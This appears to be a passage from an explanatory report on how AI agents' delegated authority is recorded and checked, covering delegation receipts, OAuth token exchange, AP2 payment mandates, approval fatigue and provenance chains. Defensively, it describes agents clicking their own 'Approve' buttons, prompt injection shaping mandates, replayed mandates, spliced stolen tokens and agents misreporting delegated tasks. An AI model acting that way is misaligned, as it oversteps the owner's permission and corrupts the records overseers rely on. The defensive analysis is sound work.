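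The working group had doubts too. According to the minutes of a June meeting, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards". Sheffer mainly worried that the draft did not explain clearly how the workload standards and OAuth fit together, especially for authorization. Carleton asked for specific example deployments of delegation. Both points concern the link between the agent and its owner's permission, which matters most here.

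### Having the owner sign first

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, objects that schemes like these assume the operator is honest. The drive can check that the agent may delete files, but not whether the operator passed on the owner's wishes correctly. The operator writes the agent's standing instructions, can change them at any time, and keeps the logs. Nelson argues that if the owner disputes an action, the only record of what she authorized is the operator's account, which nobody can verify.

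This is a little unfair to OAuth. When the drive company runs the authorization server, its record of the consent screen does not depend on the operator. But that record covers only the access the owner approved, not what the operator told her the agent would do with it, and on that point Nelson is right.

Under the protocol, the operator shows the owner its instructions to the agent before the agent starts, along with a proposed scope, prohibitions and a time window. She reviews them and uses her private key to sign a "delegation receipt" that includes a hash of the instructions. She or her software then submits the receipt to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but exposes changes to old ones. The log adds a trusted timestamp, and the agent may not act until the log has confirmed the entry.

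Nelson bans ordinary language from the scope. Each entry pairs an operation with a resource, such as "delete" with "Invoices", and the agent may do only what the receipt lists. The owner could add the prohibition "deny:delete:Tax", which no later instruction from the operator can override.

Before each action, the agent's software runs up to fifteen checks. It first looks for a revocation, then tests the signature, the time window, the scope and the prohibitions. It also hashes the operator's current instructions and compares the result with the hash in the receipt. If the operator has since added "delete anything that looks unused", the two hashes differ and the agent has to stop.

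In an April 2026 version, Nelson wrote that the protocol removed the operator as a trusted third party. In the June version, Nelson claims only that it reduces reliance on the operator, which is more accurate because the checks run in the agent's software, and the operator usually controls that software. Nelson concedes that a compromised agent could pass the check and then ignore the scope. The instruction hash has a similar weakness. Someone has to supply the current instructions for comparison, and a dishonest operator could give the checker the old text and the model a new one. Proving a departure from the instructions requires both the instructions the operator promised to use and the ones the model received. The public log holds only the promised instructions, so it is not enough by itself to prove every departure, although Nelson says it is.

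The full design tries to close these gaps with isolated hardware that measures the software running on it and operating system controls that block actions outside the scope. The prototype from Authproof, the company Nelson gives as an affiliation, passes 1,305 tests but so far only simulates the hardware measurement. The text is also rough in places. Its recommended default prohibitions include "deny:delete:*", and Nelson defines the asterisk as matching every resource. Read literally, a receipt with these defaults would block the deletions it lists as allowed. Nelson presents the protocol as one person's proposal in *Individual Submission*, a message to an IETF mailing list, so unlike AIMS, the protocol has no working group behind it.

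The signed receipt would still be useful even if nobody ran any of the fifteen checks. Suppose the operator showed the owner instructions that covered only invoices, and she signed them. The operator could not later claim she had agreed to instructions that also covered tax records, as long as somebody kept a copy of the text that matches the hash.

### How a valid credential can mislead

The most common problem is probably still an overly broad scope. Nelson gives the example of a user who lets an agent write to her calendar and does not expect it to delete all her existing events. The protocol partly addresses this with a rehearsal. The agent first attempts the task in a sandbox, with no access to the real resources, while the software records everything it tries to reach. The owner then gets a plain-language summary and signs only what she approves. A rehearsal might have warned the owner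 about the tax records, but since the sandbox has no access to her real drive, the agent might never come across the folder that mixes them with invoices.

If a token works for any holder, a stolen copy passes every check. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or a crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction, perhaps for a larger sum. The service's log would then attribute to the agent a transaction it never made. A stolen signing key is worse, because the thief can sign new grants. Nelson recommends keeping keys in hardware that won't release them, and requires an owner who discovers a theft to revoke every active receipt immediately. An owner who regrets a grant could also pretend that somebody stole her key. Her claim would be more convincing if she had revoked the key's receipts before the dispute began.

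Sometimes an agent has no credential of its own to check. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's username and password. The portal treats the login as the doctor's and opens every record, including a video of a specialist's assessment. The agent can't process video, so it makes a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent had used a separate credential, the portal could have requested that a human review the video. With the shared login, the portal's log would show the doctor reading those files, and anyone investigating the agent's actions later would first have to prove that an agent was involved.

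People also share accounts. If a couple use the same drive account, "owner-4821" could be either of them, and the one who approved the access may not be the one who lost the tax records. A passkey makes it harder for a stranger to sign in, but it doesn't help if both partners have one. In a company, the server may correctly identify the person who signs in, but she may still have no right to let an agent delete the accounts.

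Delegation receipts have a similar problem, because the checker tests the signature against a public key inside the receipt, and none of the fifteen checks establishes that the key is the owner's. An operator could create a new pair of keys, sign a receipt that grants broad permissions and pass the signature test. Someone other than the operator needs to vouch for whose key it is. South and colleagues handle this better, because their delegation token refers to an ID token from a login provider. The provider can still be wrong about who signed in, but a dishonest operator would have to fool the provider first.

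A token can still pass a check after the owner has withdrawn permission. Suppose the authorization server issues the sample token at 9:00, the owner withdraws her permission at 9:10, and the agent deletes the tax records at 9:40. A drive that checks tokens by itself accepts the request, because the signature is valid and the token doesn't expire until 10:00. A check with the authorization server should have shown that the token was no longer active. The drive acted properly on the information it had, but the agent no longer had permission. The token looks the same whether or not permission was withdrawn, so the reviewer needs the server's record of the withdrawal.

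Kasselman and colleagues handle changes in permission mainly through short credential lifetimes and notices to services. A service that receives a notice must enforce it "without undue delay", but signing up for notices is optional. Nelson recommends that software check for revocations every 60 seconds in real-time work and every five minutes in batch work, though by default it may rely on revocation data up to an hour old. Even a one-minute delay is long enough for an agent to delete many files. If permission is revoked during an action, Nelson allows the agent to finish reading a file but requires it to abort a deletion.

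### From the grant to the action

Even if the right person made a narrow grant that nobody stole or withdrew, the credential shows only that the authorization server issued the grant. It doesn't show that the agent used it, because a token looks the same whether or not the agent has used it. The owner's phone, her laptop and a backup program may also have been able to delete the same files that morning. To connect the deletion to the grant, the reviewer needs a record from the drive that lists "tok-77f3" next to the name of the deleted file.

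The token doesn't identify the file, since "files.delete" covers every file in the account. The mailing-list archive of the IETF (2026) has a long thread from early September on how to bind an OAuth-authorized call to the specific arguments of a tool call, such as a file name. If the agent signs the request's target and contents, and the drive keeps the signed request, the drive can later show that somebody with the agent's private key asked it to delete that file. The drive's log would still have to show that it carried out the request.

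## Does a recorded approval show that a person authorized this action?

Suppose the operator finds one more line in the agent's log, written two minutes before the tax records disappeared: "Delete 212 files? User confirmed: yes." If the owner clicked yes, her complaint is much weaker. But the harness wrote that line, and it could have done so without a click from her. Her partner may have clicked while she was out of the room. She may have chosen "don't ask again" in October, after which the harness logged yes each time without asking. If the agent can control the mouse, it may have clicked the button itself.

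A confirmation of this kind is a click or reply that the agent's own interface records, whereas the authorization server issues a grant after the owner signs in. The deletion shows why Kasselman and colleagues don't accept a confirmation without a grant. The drive receives only a request and an access token, and the token is the same whether she clicked yes, clicked no or never saw the question. So the click restrains the agent only if the harness enforces it, and the only record of the click belongs to the operator, who is a party to the dispute.

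### Sending the question to the owner's phone

The draft's remedy is for the agent to turn the confirmation into a request to the authorization server. It suggests a protocol called CIBA, which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specified for cases where a business has to reach a customer without going through her browser. One of their examples is a bank teller who needs to check a customer's identity. With the invoice agent it would work like this:

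1. The agent authenticates to the authorization server, asks for permission to delete files and identifies the owner, for instance by her email address.
2. The server replies at once with a reference number for the request.
3. The server contacts the owner's phone. She signs in there and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the server issues an access token. Depending on the setup, the agent keeps checking until the token is ready, gets a notice to collect it, or receives it directly.

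If the drive company runs the server, a reviewer has a record outside the operator's control that somebody signed in as the owner at 9:38 and approved the request. The record only helps if the agent couldn't delete files before that approval. An agent that still holds the broad token from March can skip the phone approval, and the drive will accept its requests as before.

The request can include a short message, such as "K7-42", that appears on both her phone and the screen where she is working, so she can tell which request she is answering. An optional secret code, known to her and the server, prevents anyone without it from sending a prompt to her phone. Neither feature narrows the permission, so approving "Delete old invoices" can still produce a token for the whole drive.

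Kasselman and colleagues also note that CIBA fits poorly when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task, because only the agent, as the client, can start a request. If the agent reached a folder of tax records that required new approval, the drive would have to refuse access and rely on the agent to ask the user. They expect this case to need further design work.

### Tying the yes to the details

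An approval can be much narrower if it includes a hash of what the owner approved. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment system that does this, designed by their company, ChainIT. The software writes out the payer, recipient, destination account, amount, currency and several other details in a fixed format, then hashes the result. The person sees the details and approves the hash. Just before the money moves, the payment system hashes the actual instruction and compares the two hashes. If the agent has changed the account number or raised the amount from $400 to $4,000, the hashes differ and the payment fails.

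The fixed format matters because "$400" and "400.00 USD" have different hashes. The details also include a nonce, a number that the system uses only once, so a second payment of $400 to the same account needs its own approval.

The same method would work for files. The agent could list all 212, with a hash of each file's contents beside its name, and the owner could approve a hash of the whole list. If the agent then added "tax-2019.pdf", the approval would no longer match the list. Because the list includes content hashes, the approval would also no longer match if somebody replaced a file with a different one of the same name.

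A hash can't show what was on the approver's screen. Blackburn and colleagues mention a case in which two people properly approve a payment, but the details on their screen don't match the file the bank later receives. The software that displays the details therefore has to use the same data as the software that hashes them.

Kasselman and colleagues suggest something similar for use inside a service. When a request arrives, the service can exchange the access token for a "transaction token" that includes details such as the payment amount. A thief can't use this token to make a larger one. But the token protects only the details that reached the service, which may already differ from what the owner approved.

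### Keeping the agent away from the button

An agent that works through a browser can click anything on the screen, which may include an "Approve" button. It may do so without malice, because a dialog box is blocking its task and clicking "Approve" is often the quickest way to close it. The log then shows an approval that looks just like one from the owner.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for purchases by agents. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message tricks the model into following a stranger's instructions. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the owner gives consent, called the "Trusted Surface", must run on ordinary software without a language model. If the agent's provider signs approvals, it must ensure that the agent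 can't read the signing key or use it without going through that screen.

Blackburn and colleagues set a similar limit. Their agent may gather information and propose a payment, but payment systems must reject the credential it uses for that work. Approval by fingerprint on a separate phone also helps, unless the owner has given the agent control of that phone too.

### Who signs what in AP2

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The FIDO Alliance (2026) said in April it would draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to write standards for purchases by agents. The version of AP2 described here is 0.2, also from April.

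AP2 records approvals in signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Either can be "closed", applying to one finished shopping cart, or "open", setting limits for a cart that doesn't exist yet.

| Document | Who signs | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
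| Checkout | Merchant | The goods, price and terms |
| Open mandates | Owner, through the Trusted Surface | Her limits and the agent's public key |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Owner if present, otherwise the agent | A hash of the merchant's checkout |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Owner if present, otherwise the agent | The same hash, plus the payee, amount and card |
| Checkout Receipt | Merchant | A hash of the Checkout Mandate, and an order number or error |
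| Payment Receipt | Payment processor | A hash of the Payment Mandate, and the result |

When the owner is present, she sees the finished cart and approves it. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, such as her digital wallet, which checks the mandate and returns a payment token. The merchant receives the token and the Checkout Mandate, compares that mandate with the cart it signed, and starts the payment. Both mandates contain the hash of the same cart, so the agent can't get approval for one cart and pay for another.

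If she has gone to bed, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. It has to present them along with the open mandates she approved earlier, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against her limits.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a reviewer in a dispute recomputes the hash of the merchant's cart, checks it against both mandates, and matches each receipt to its mandate. The merchant and the payment companies can supply copies, so the company that runs the agent doesn't hold the only record. But the protocol leaves others to decide how long anyone must keep these documents.

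AP2 allows two arrangements for the signature that the table attributes to the owner. In one, the Trusted Surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer gave her in advance. In the other, the agent's provider signs after getting her consent on its own screen, and merchants accept the signature because they trust the provider. The second signature proves that the provider claims she agreed. This is better evidence than a log entry because the provider can't change it later or deny having signed it, but in a dispute between her and the provider, it is a claim by one of the two sides.

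### One pair of running shoes

Suppose the owner tells a shopping agent on Monday, "Buy me a pair of running shoes, up to $120, by Friday." She won't be there when it buys them, so the agent drafts open mandates and she approves them. In simplified form they might contain:

```
Open Checkout Mandate
  Acceptable items:  RUN-41, RUN-58, RUN-77
  Quantity:          1

Open Payment Mandate
  Currency:          USD
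  Maximum:           12000 (in cents)
  Pay no later than: end of Friday, 11 December 2026
  Linked to:         hash of the Open Checkout Mandate
```

Neither mandate contains "running shoes" as a condition. AP2's standard limits on goods work by product number, so the agent has to turn her words into a list of particular products before she signs. Here is what happens if the agent tries three purchases, with the sandals tested under a fresh copy of the mandates:

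| Purchase | Product and quantity | Price and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUN-58, $95, Wednesday | On the list, one pair | Within the limits | Goes through |
| Another RUN-58, $95, Thursday | On the list, one pair | Within the limits | Depends on whether anyone checks for earlier purchases |
| Sandals, $115, Thursday | Not on the list | Within the limits | The merchant refuses |

The sandals fail only because the merchant checks the product number. A payment company that checked only price and date would have approved them. And if the agent had put a sandal on the list, perhaps because its title was "Trail Runner", and the owner had approved the list without noticing, the sandal would have passed every check. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) point out this gap in version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate*. Product listings, tool results and messages from other agents all shape a mandate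 before anyone signs it, and the signature does not protect these inputs. They found no complete public deployment of the protocol, so they built their own test system to study it.

The price and date limits are exact, but they may not match exactly what she meant. The $120 limit applies to the total paid, so a $115 pair with $8 shipping fails, even if she was thinking only of the price of the shoes. "By Friday" became the payment deadline. If she needs the shoes for a race on Saturday, a pair the agent buys on Friday evening satisfies the mandate but arrives too late.

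### The second pair

If the agent had put two pairs in one cart, the merchant would have rejected it for having the wrong quantity. Two carts with one pair each are harder to catch because each purchase stays within its limit, as with the two purchasing agents in Zhou and Zhang's example. If the carts go to different merchants, neither would know about the other's sale, so someone else has to keep track of whether the agent has already used the mandate.

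AP2 relies mainly on the agent's side to prevent overlapping purchases under the same open mandate. The ordinary software around the model must not sign a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Under the specification, payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. They seem better placed to do it, since the credential provider sees both payments and doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. If an open mandate for repeated purchases sets a total budget, the companies that check it have to keep a running total.

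*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) describes a related weakness in the earlier version of AP2. Someone could present a valid mandate more than once, or for a different merchant or task than the owner intended, and the signature would still be valid. Repeated use can happen without an attacker, because an agent that gets no reply may try again.

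Their remedy is a checkpoint in front of the merchant. It accepts each mandate's nonce only once, and it checks a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action against the purchase under way. In simulations it stopped every replay and redirection they tried, and took about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions a second. As expected, the comparison system stopped none, because they had built it without these checks. Accepting each nonce only once and checking the context stop different attacks, so a system needs both.

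Aviv and colleagues credit AP2 version 0.2 with defenses against replay. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) still finds that the specification leaves some checks on freshness and on the payee unenforced. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the companies involved enforced single use, rather than assume they did because they used AP2.

### How people answer permission requests

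Even if the right person approved the action and the record links her approval to the right details, she may not have read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is little evidence that users approve without reading, since most prompts are for harmless commands that people should approve.

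In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had earlier called this problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

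In a real dispute, each of the 910 approvals of a dangerous command would look valid, because the right person clicked on the right prompt at the recorded time. There is reason to discount the result a little, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. Even so, approval of the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon is weak evidence that the owner considered the question. It would help to know how many prompts came before it and how long it was on the screen.

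An action is often recorded as allowed when nobody clicked to approve it. Anthropic says 62% of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If a log records only "allowed", a reader can't tell whether the person approved the action when it happened or chose a setting months earlier that let it through.

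In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 people train a simulated assistant by telling it which personal data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service. According to Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* (December 2025), about 95% of participants allowed automatic sharing at least once, and about 90% shared something that the task didn't need.

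People were more careful in some cases than in others. They withheld Social Security numbers almost half the time, even in tasks that required them. About 56% chose "share always" for entertainment, but only 22% did for finance. When the assistant asked for data irrelevant to the task, the proportion choosing "share always" fell from roughly 83% to 74%. The scenarios were imaginary, so the exact rates may not carry over to real data. Still, the results suggest that a person's blanket permission for film recommendations is weak evidence of what she would allow with her bank account.

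Wu and colleagues propose that software should learn people's preferences and answer permission requests for them. Their model predicted participants' decisions correctly 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when limited to high-confidence predictions. This could spare people from answering many requests themselves. But predicting that the owner would approve an action doesn't show that she did, and at 85.1% accuracy about one prediction in seven is wrong. The record should at least show which answers came from the model.

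### Approving each action or a whole batch

If the invoice agent asked about each of the 212 files, the owner would have a precise record of 212 approvals, but she would probably have stopped reading the requests long before the one for the tax records. She might read a single request for all the files properly, but one careless yes would approve every file.

Anthropic's figures give some support to asking for approval less often. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. The gap doesn't measure attention alone, because people also reject plans when they prefer a different approach, but the high rejection rate suggests that users do read many of the plans.

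Approval of a batch is good evidence of authorization only if it's clear exactly what the batch includes. "The old invoices" is too vague, because someone still has to decide later which files it covers. A list of 212 files is specific enough, and so is "one pair from these three, at most $120, by Friday", provided that someone counts the pairs bought. Even with an exact list, a person can easily miss a tax return on line 140, so the agent should put files that don't look like invoices at the top, or leave them out and ask about them separately.

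For most work, one approval of a defined batch is probably better than a long series of prompts, with separate questions kept for actions that are unusual or hard to undo. Blackburn and colleagues apply this to payments. The agent can pay within its limits without asking, but it needs fresh approval from a person for a new recipient, a changed account, a higher amount or an irreversible payment method.

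Anthropic has made an automated check the default for many users. In the company's experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, although the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The check may well protect an owner better than she would by approving commands herself when tired. But when it lets a command through, the record shows only that software found the command acceptable. To determine whether the owner permitted it, a reviewer has to look at what she approved beforehand.

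## What happens to the record when one agent passes work to another?

Suppose the owner's assistant passes the job of clearing out the old invoices to a sorting agent. The sorting agent finds the files and passes the deleting to a cleanup agent. The sequence of grants from the owner through the three agents is a delegation chain. The drive interacts only with the cleanup agent, which has never had contact with the owner.

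Many current systems would have no such chain to inspect. According to an article published by O'Reilly, each further agent usually either reuses the first agent's token, which gives it more access than it needs, or has no token, so its part in the work isn't tracked. The article's author is developing a delegation protocol and so has an interest in drawing attention to this gap, but the point follows from how tokens work. If all three agents use the assistant's token, the drive's log will record every action as the assistant's.

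### Each grant can only narrow the one before

Most proposals for delegation chains share one rule, which is that an agent can't pass on more permission than it has. For the invoice job, the grants might be:

| From | To | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Assistant | Read and delete in "Invoices 2015" to "Invoices 2018", until 18:00 |
| Assistant | Sorting agent | Read and delete in "Invoices 2015" and "Invoices 2016", until 12:00 |
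| Sorting agent | Cleanup agent | Delete in "Invoices 2015", until 10:00 |

If the cleanup agent deletes a file in "Invoices 2016", it has exceeded its own grant, even though both agents above it had permission to delete that file. If the sorting agent had told it to delete files in "Tax" as well, that part of the grant would be invalid, because the sorting agent did not have that permission itself. A reviewer with all three grants can find the step at which an agent exceeded its permission.

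Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, an IETF draft, write the rule as an intersection of four sets. The receiving agent may do only what appears in all of them:

1. what the delegating agent has permission to pass on;
2. what the receiving agent's own credential allows;
3. what the delegating agent grants for this job;
4. what the receiving organization's policy permits.

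Suppose the assistant tries to give the sorting agent permission to delete files in "Invoices 2015", "Invoices 2016" and "Tax". The sorting agent's credential and the drive's policy allow deletion anywhere, but the assistant can pass on permission for only the four invoice folders. The sorting agent can therefore delete files only in "Invoices 2015" and "Invoices 2016".

Under this draft, a grant can be as broad as the one before it. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) requires each grant to be strictly narrower. Read literally, that rule would prevent an agent with permission to delete a single file from passing the job on unless the agent added some other limit, such as an earlier deadline.

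Another, less obvious drawback of the rule is that an agent must hold any permission it passes on, even one it doesn't need for its own work. The O'Reilly article describes a payer who asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent passes the request to a banking agent. The article argues that only the banking agent should have authority to move money. But if the banking agent's authority comes through the bookkeeping agent, the bookkeeping agent must have it first. Similarly, the sorting agent only looks for files but has to hold permission to delete them. The owner could avoid this by authorizing the cleanup agent directly, but she would then have to know that it exists.

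### How OAuth records the earlier agents

The standard method for passing on an OAuth permission is token exchange, also known as RFC 8693, which the IETF published in 2020. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program that has received a token can trade it for a new one. In the invoice example, the sorting agent would send the authorization server the token it got from the assistant, along with a second token that identifies the sorting agent. The server checks both and issues a new token, which still has the owner as its subject but lists the sorting agent as the "actor". The cleanup agent then does the same. Its final token might include these fields:

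```
{
  "sub": "owner-4821",
  "aud": "drive-api",
  "scope": "files.delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "sorting-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" field identifies the agent now acting, and the most deeply nested one identifies the first agent in the chain. The server doesn't have to include these fields. If the request contains no token for the actor, the new token identifies only the owner, and the drive can't detect that an agent is involved. The standard calls this impersonation.

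Under the standard, the drive may consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the deletion. Earlier actors are "informational only". So if the drive company distrusts the sorting agent, it can't refuse the request on the ground that the agent appears in the history. The authorization server would have to refuse before issuing the token. A reviewer therefore can't treat the drive's acceptance as evidence that anyone checked the earlier agents.

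An exchange happens once, and the standard does not require later changes to the old token to affect the new one. If the owner revokes the assistant's token, the cleanup agent's token may continue to work, because each system decides whether to pass on a revocation. The standard also does not require the new scope to be narrower than the old one.

Sweeney describes a more serious problem, reported to the IETF's OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain can present an owner's token from one job with an actor's token from another. Both tokens are genuine, so the authorization server may sign a new one recording a delegation that never happened. The optional "may_act" field can specify in advance who may act for the owner, and a server that required it could refuse many of these combinations.

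As a remedy, Sweeney proposes a delegation server that signs a receipt each time one agent passes work to another. The receipt contains the serial numbers of the old and new tokens, the identifiers of both agents, and the narrowed permission. A reviewer can follow the receipts from the last token back to the owner's consent, and a mismatched pair of tokens would not match the serial numbers on the receipt. The server must cancel a revoked token within one second and everything derived from it within five seconds. The scheme depends on this one server, which takes part in every step and also holds the owner's credentials.

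Others are trying to fill the same gap within OAuth. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check a chain of actors, because the standard has no common rules for doing so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that there is no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token.

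### Recording what each agent thought the job was

A list of three agents doesn't show how "Clear out my old invoices" turned into the deletion of tax records. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes a separate record called Human Delegation Provenance, which travels with the task. It starts with the owner's identity, her request and the limits she declared. The issuer, the system or person that creates the record on her behalf, signs this first part. Each agent then adds an entry, called a hop, with its identifier, the time and a summary of what it is doing. The entries might read:

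| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Owner's request | Clear out my old invoices |
| Hop 1, assistant | Delete invoices from before 2019 |
| Hop 2, sorting agent | Empty the folder "Invoices 2015" |
| Hop 3, cleanup agent | Delete 212 files in "Invoices 2015" |

The job changed from "invoices" to "everything in this folder" at hop 2. Every agent stayed within its scope, so the access tokens would not show the change.

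Each hop has a signature that covers the first signature, all the earlier hops with their signatures, and the new hop. If somebody later changes hop 1 to "Delete everything from before 2019", the signatures on hops 1, 2 and 3 all fail. In Dalugoda's paper, a recipient makes seven checks before relying on the record:

1. The protocol version is one it supports.
2. The record has not expired.
3. The first signature matches the issuer's public key.
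4. The hops are numbered in order, with no gaps or duplicates.
5. Every hop's signature is valid.
6. The chain is no longer than the owner's limit, if she set one.
7. The record belongs to the current session.

The recipient can check the chain offline because it needs only the public key, the session's identifier and the time. Dalugoda estimates that checking a chain of ten hops takes less than two milliseconds.

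By October 2026, the protocol's purpose had narrowed to auditing. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), a revised IETF draft, removes the expiry and session checks and forbids services to allow or refuse anything based on the record. Dalugoda argues that a second access check beside the service's own gives attackers another target. Auditors now treat a missing or invalid record as a finding. If an agent adds a hop after the owner's authorization period has ended, the signature remains valid and the auditor reports the hop as late.

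The checks detect a missing hop unless it was the last one. In a three-hop record, if somebody removes hop 2, the numbering has a gap and the signature on hop 3 fails. If somebody removes hop 3, the remaining record passes, because no later signature covers the missing entry. The spring paper claimed that the checks would detect the removal of any hop, but the October draft treats a missing last hop as a separate problem. A reader who knows which agent presented the record can still detect a missing last hop, because in a complete chain that agent also wrote the last hop. For example, if the cleanup agent presents a record that ends with the sorting agent, the record is incomplete.

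An agent that misreports what it passed on is harder to catch. If the sorting agent writes "Select old invoices for deletion" and then tells the cleanup agent to empty the folder, the signature is still valid even though the summary is false. Dalugoda concedes that the protocol can't detect this by itself. An auditor would have to compare the summary with the instruction the sorting agent sent, or with the drive's log.

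In the current version, the issuer's key signs the first part of the record and every hop. A hop's signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the agent wrote it. Anyone with that key could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. If the operator is the issuer, the record is good evidence that nobody else tampered with it later, but weak evidence that the operator didn't. Dalugoda's spring paper describes a plan to give each agent its own key in a later version.

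### Who has to sign a new link?

If each operator has its own key, no single operator can rewrite the whole chain. But this leaves open whose signature is needed when an agent run by one operator passes work to an agent run by another. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, August 2026) compares three answers. In each, the delegating agent is the "parent" and the receiving agent is the "child".

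In a signed linked list, the child's operator signs the child's record, which includes a hash of the parent's record. A Merkle chain replaces that hash with a single hash calculated from all the earlier records. The program hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash remains. This lets someone prove that a particular earlier record belongs to the chain without presenting all the others. As in the linked list, only the child's operator signs.

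When a link in the co-signed graph crosses from one operator to another, both operators must sign the same text, which contains the hash of the parent's record and the contents of the child's record.

The difference matters if a thief steals the child's key, in this case the cleanup company's, and wants to blame the assistant's operator for a deletion. The assistant's record isn't secret, so the thief can calculate its hash, put the hash in a new record and sign that record with the stolen key. The new record passes every check in a linked list or Merkle chain, because neither design requires the assistant's operator to agree. The co-signed graph rejects it, because the thief can't sign for the assistant's operator.

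| | Signed linked list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs a link between operators | Child | Child | Parent and child |
| Thief with the child's key claims a new parent | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Thief with both keys invents a link | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Average check of a chain at depth five | 24.3 microseconds | 72.7 microseconds | 499.2 microseconds |

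Two operators who collude can therefore invent a link under any of the designs, and an operator can rewrite its own part of a chain. The extra signature also requires the parent's operator to be online. If the operator refuses or doesn't answer in time, the delegation fails.

Liu and Yu also ran 27,000 altered records through their software, which rejected all of them. They rightly treat this as a test of the software rather than of the underlying cryptography. In 30 live tasks with a small language model, the average time was 813.1 milliseconds with the co-signed graph, 826.2 with the linked list, and 770.8 without any such records. The linked list does less work than the graph, so at least part of these differences is probably noise.

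The parent's consent may come late, though. The text that both operators sign includes a hash of the child's output, so the parent can't sign until that output exists. In the live test, the child had already called a tool and generated its answer by then. If the task were to delete files, a signature at that stage would show that the assistant's operator accepted the link, but not that it had agreed before the files were deleted.

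### Why ordinary logs may not show which grant applied

An agent often works under several grants of permission at once. An owner may tell her assistant on Monday to tidy her invoices and on Tuesday to prepare her accounts, and the assistant may be doing both on Wednesday. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary records can't in general show which grant each action belonged to.

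By ordinary records they mean two things. Logs list who did what to which file, when, and with what result. Traces link steps that caused one another, such as a request that triggered three others. Their example has one agent, two grants and six events, which they sort in two ways:

| Event | Trace | Sorted by trace | Sorted by tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a file in Drive | A | First grant | First grant |
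| 2. Read a Slack message | B | Second grant | Second grant |
| 3. Read another file in Drive | A | First grant | First grant |
| 4. Read a Confluence page | B | Second grant | Second grant |
| 5. Post to Slack | B | Second grant | Second grant |
| 6. Write to a file in Drive | A | First grant | First grant |

The two assignments that Mishra and Sharad present as different are the same. In both, every Drive event is in trace A and every other event is in trace B, so the example as printed doesn't show any ambiguity.

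Suppose the first grant covered reading two Drive files and posting a summary to Slack, and the second covered reading Slack and Confluence and updating a Drive file. Then events 1, 3 and 5 belong to the first grant and events 2, 4 and 6 to the second. The traces don't rule this out, because they record which steps triggered which, and a step under one grant can trigger a step under another. The log would be the same under either assignment.

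The proof extends beyond the example to any two grants and any log with at least two events. Some but not all of the events can be assigned to the first grant, and the rest to the second. There is always more than one way to do this. The log contains nothing that depends on the assignment, so it is the same in every case, and nobody can determine the right assignment from it. With six events and two grants that were each used at least once, there are 2<sup>6</sup> − 2 = 62 possible assignments.

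The proof depends mainly on the assumption that no field in the log reveals the grant. If each grant has its own token and the drive logs the token's serial number, the assumption is false and a reviewer can sort the events by grant. Other facts can also help. For example, if only one grant allowed posting to Slack, event 5 either fell under that grant or was unauthorized. But when several agents share one account, as in the O'Reilly article, their actions all look alike in the log, so a reviewer who sorts them by time or tool is guessing.

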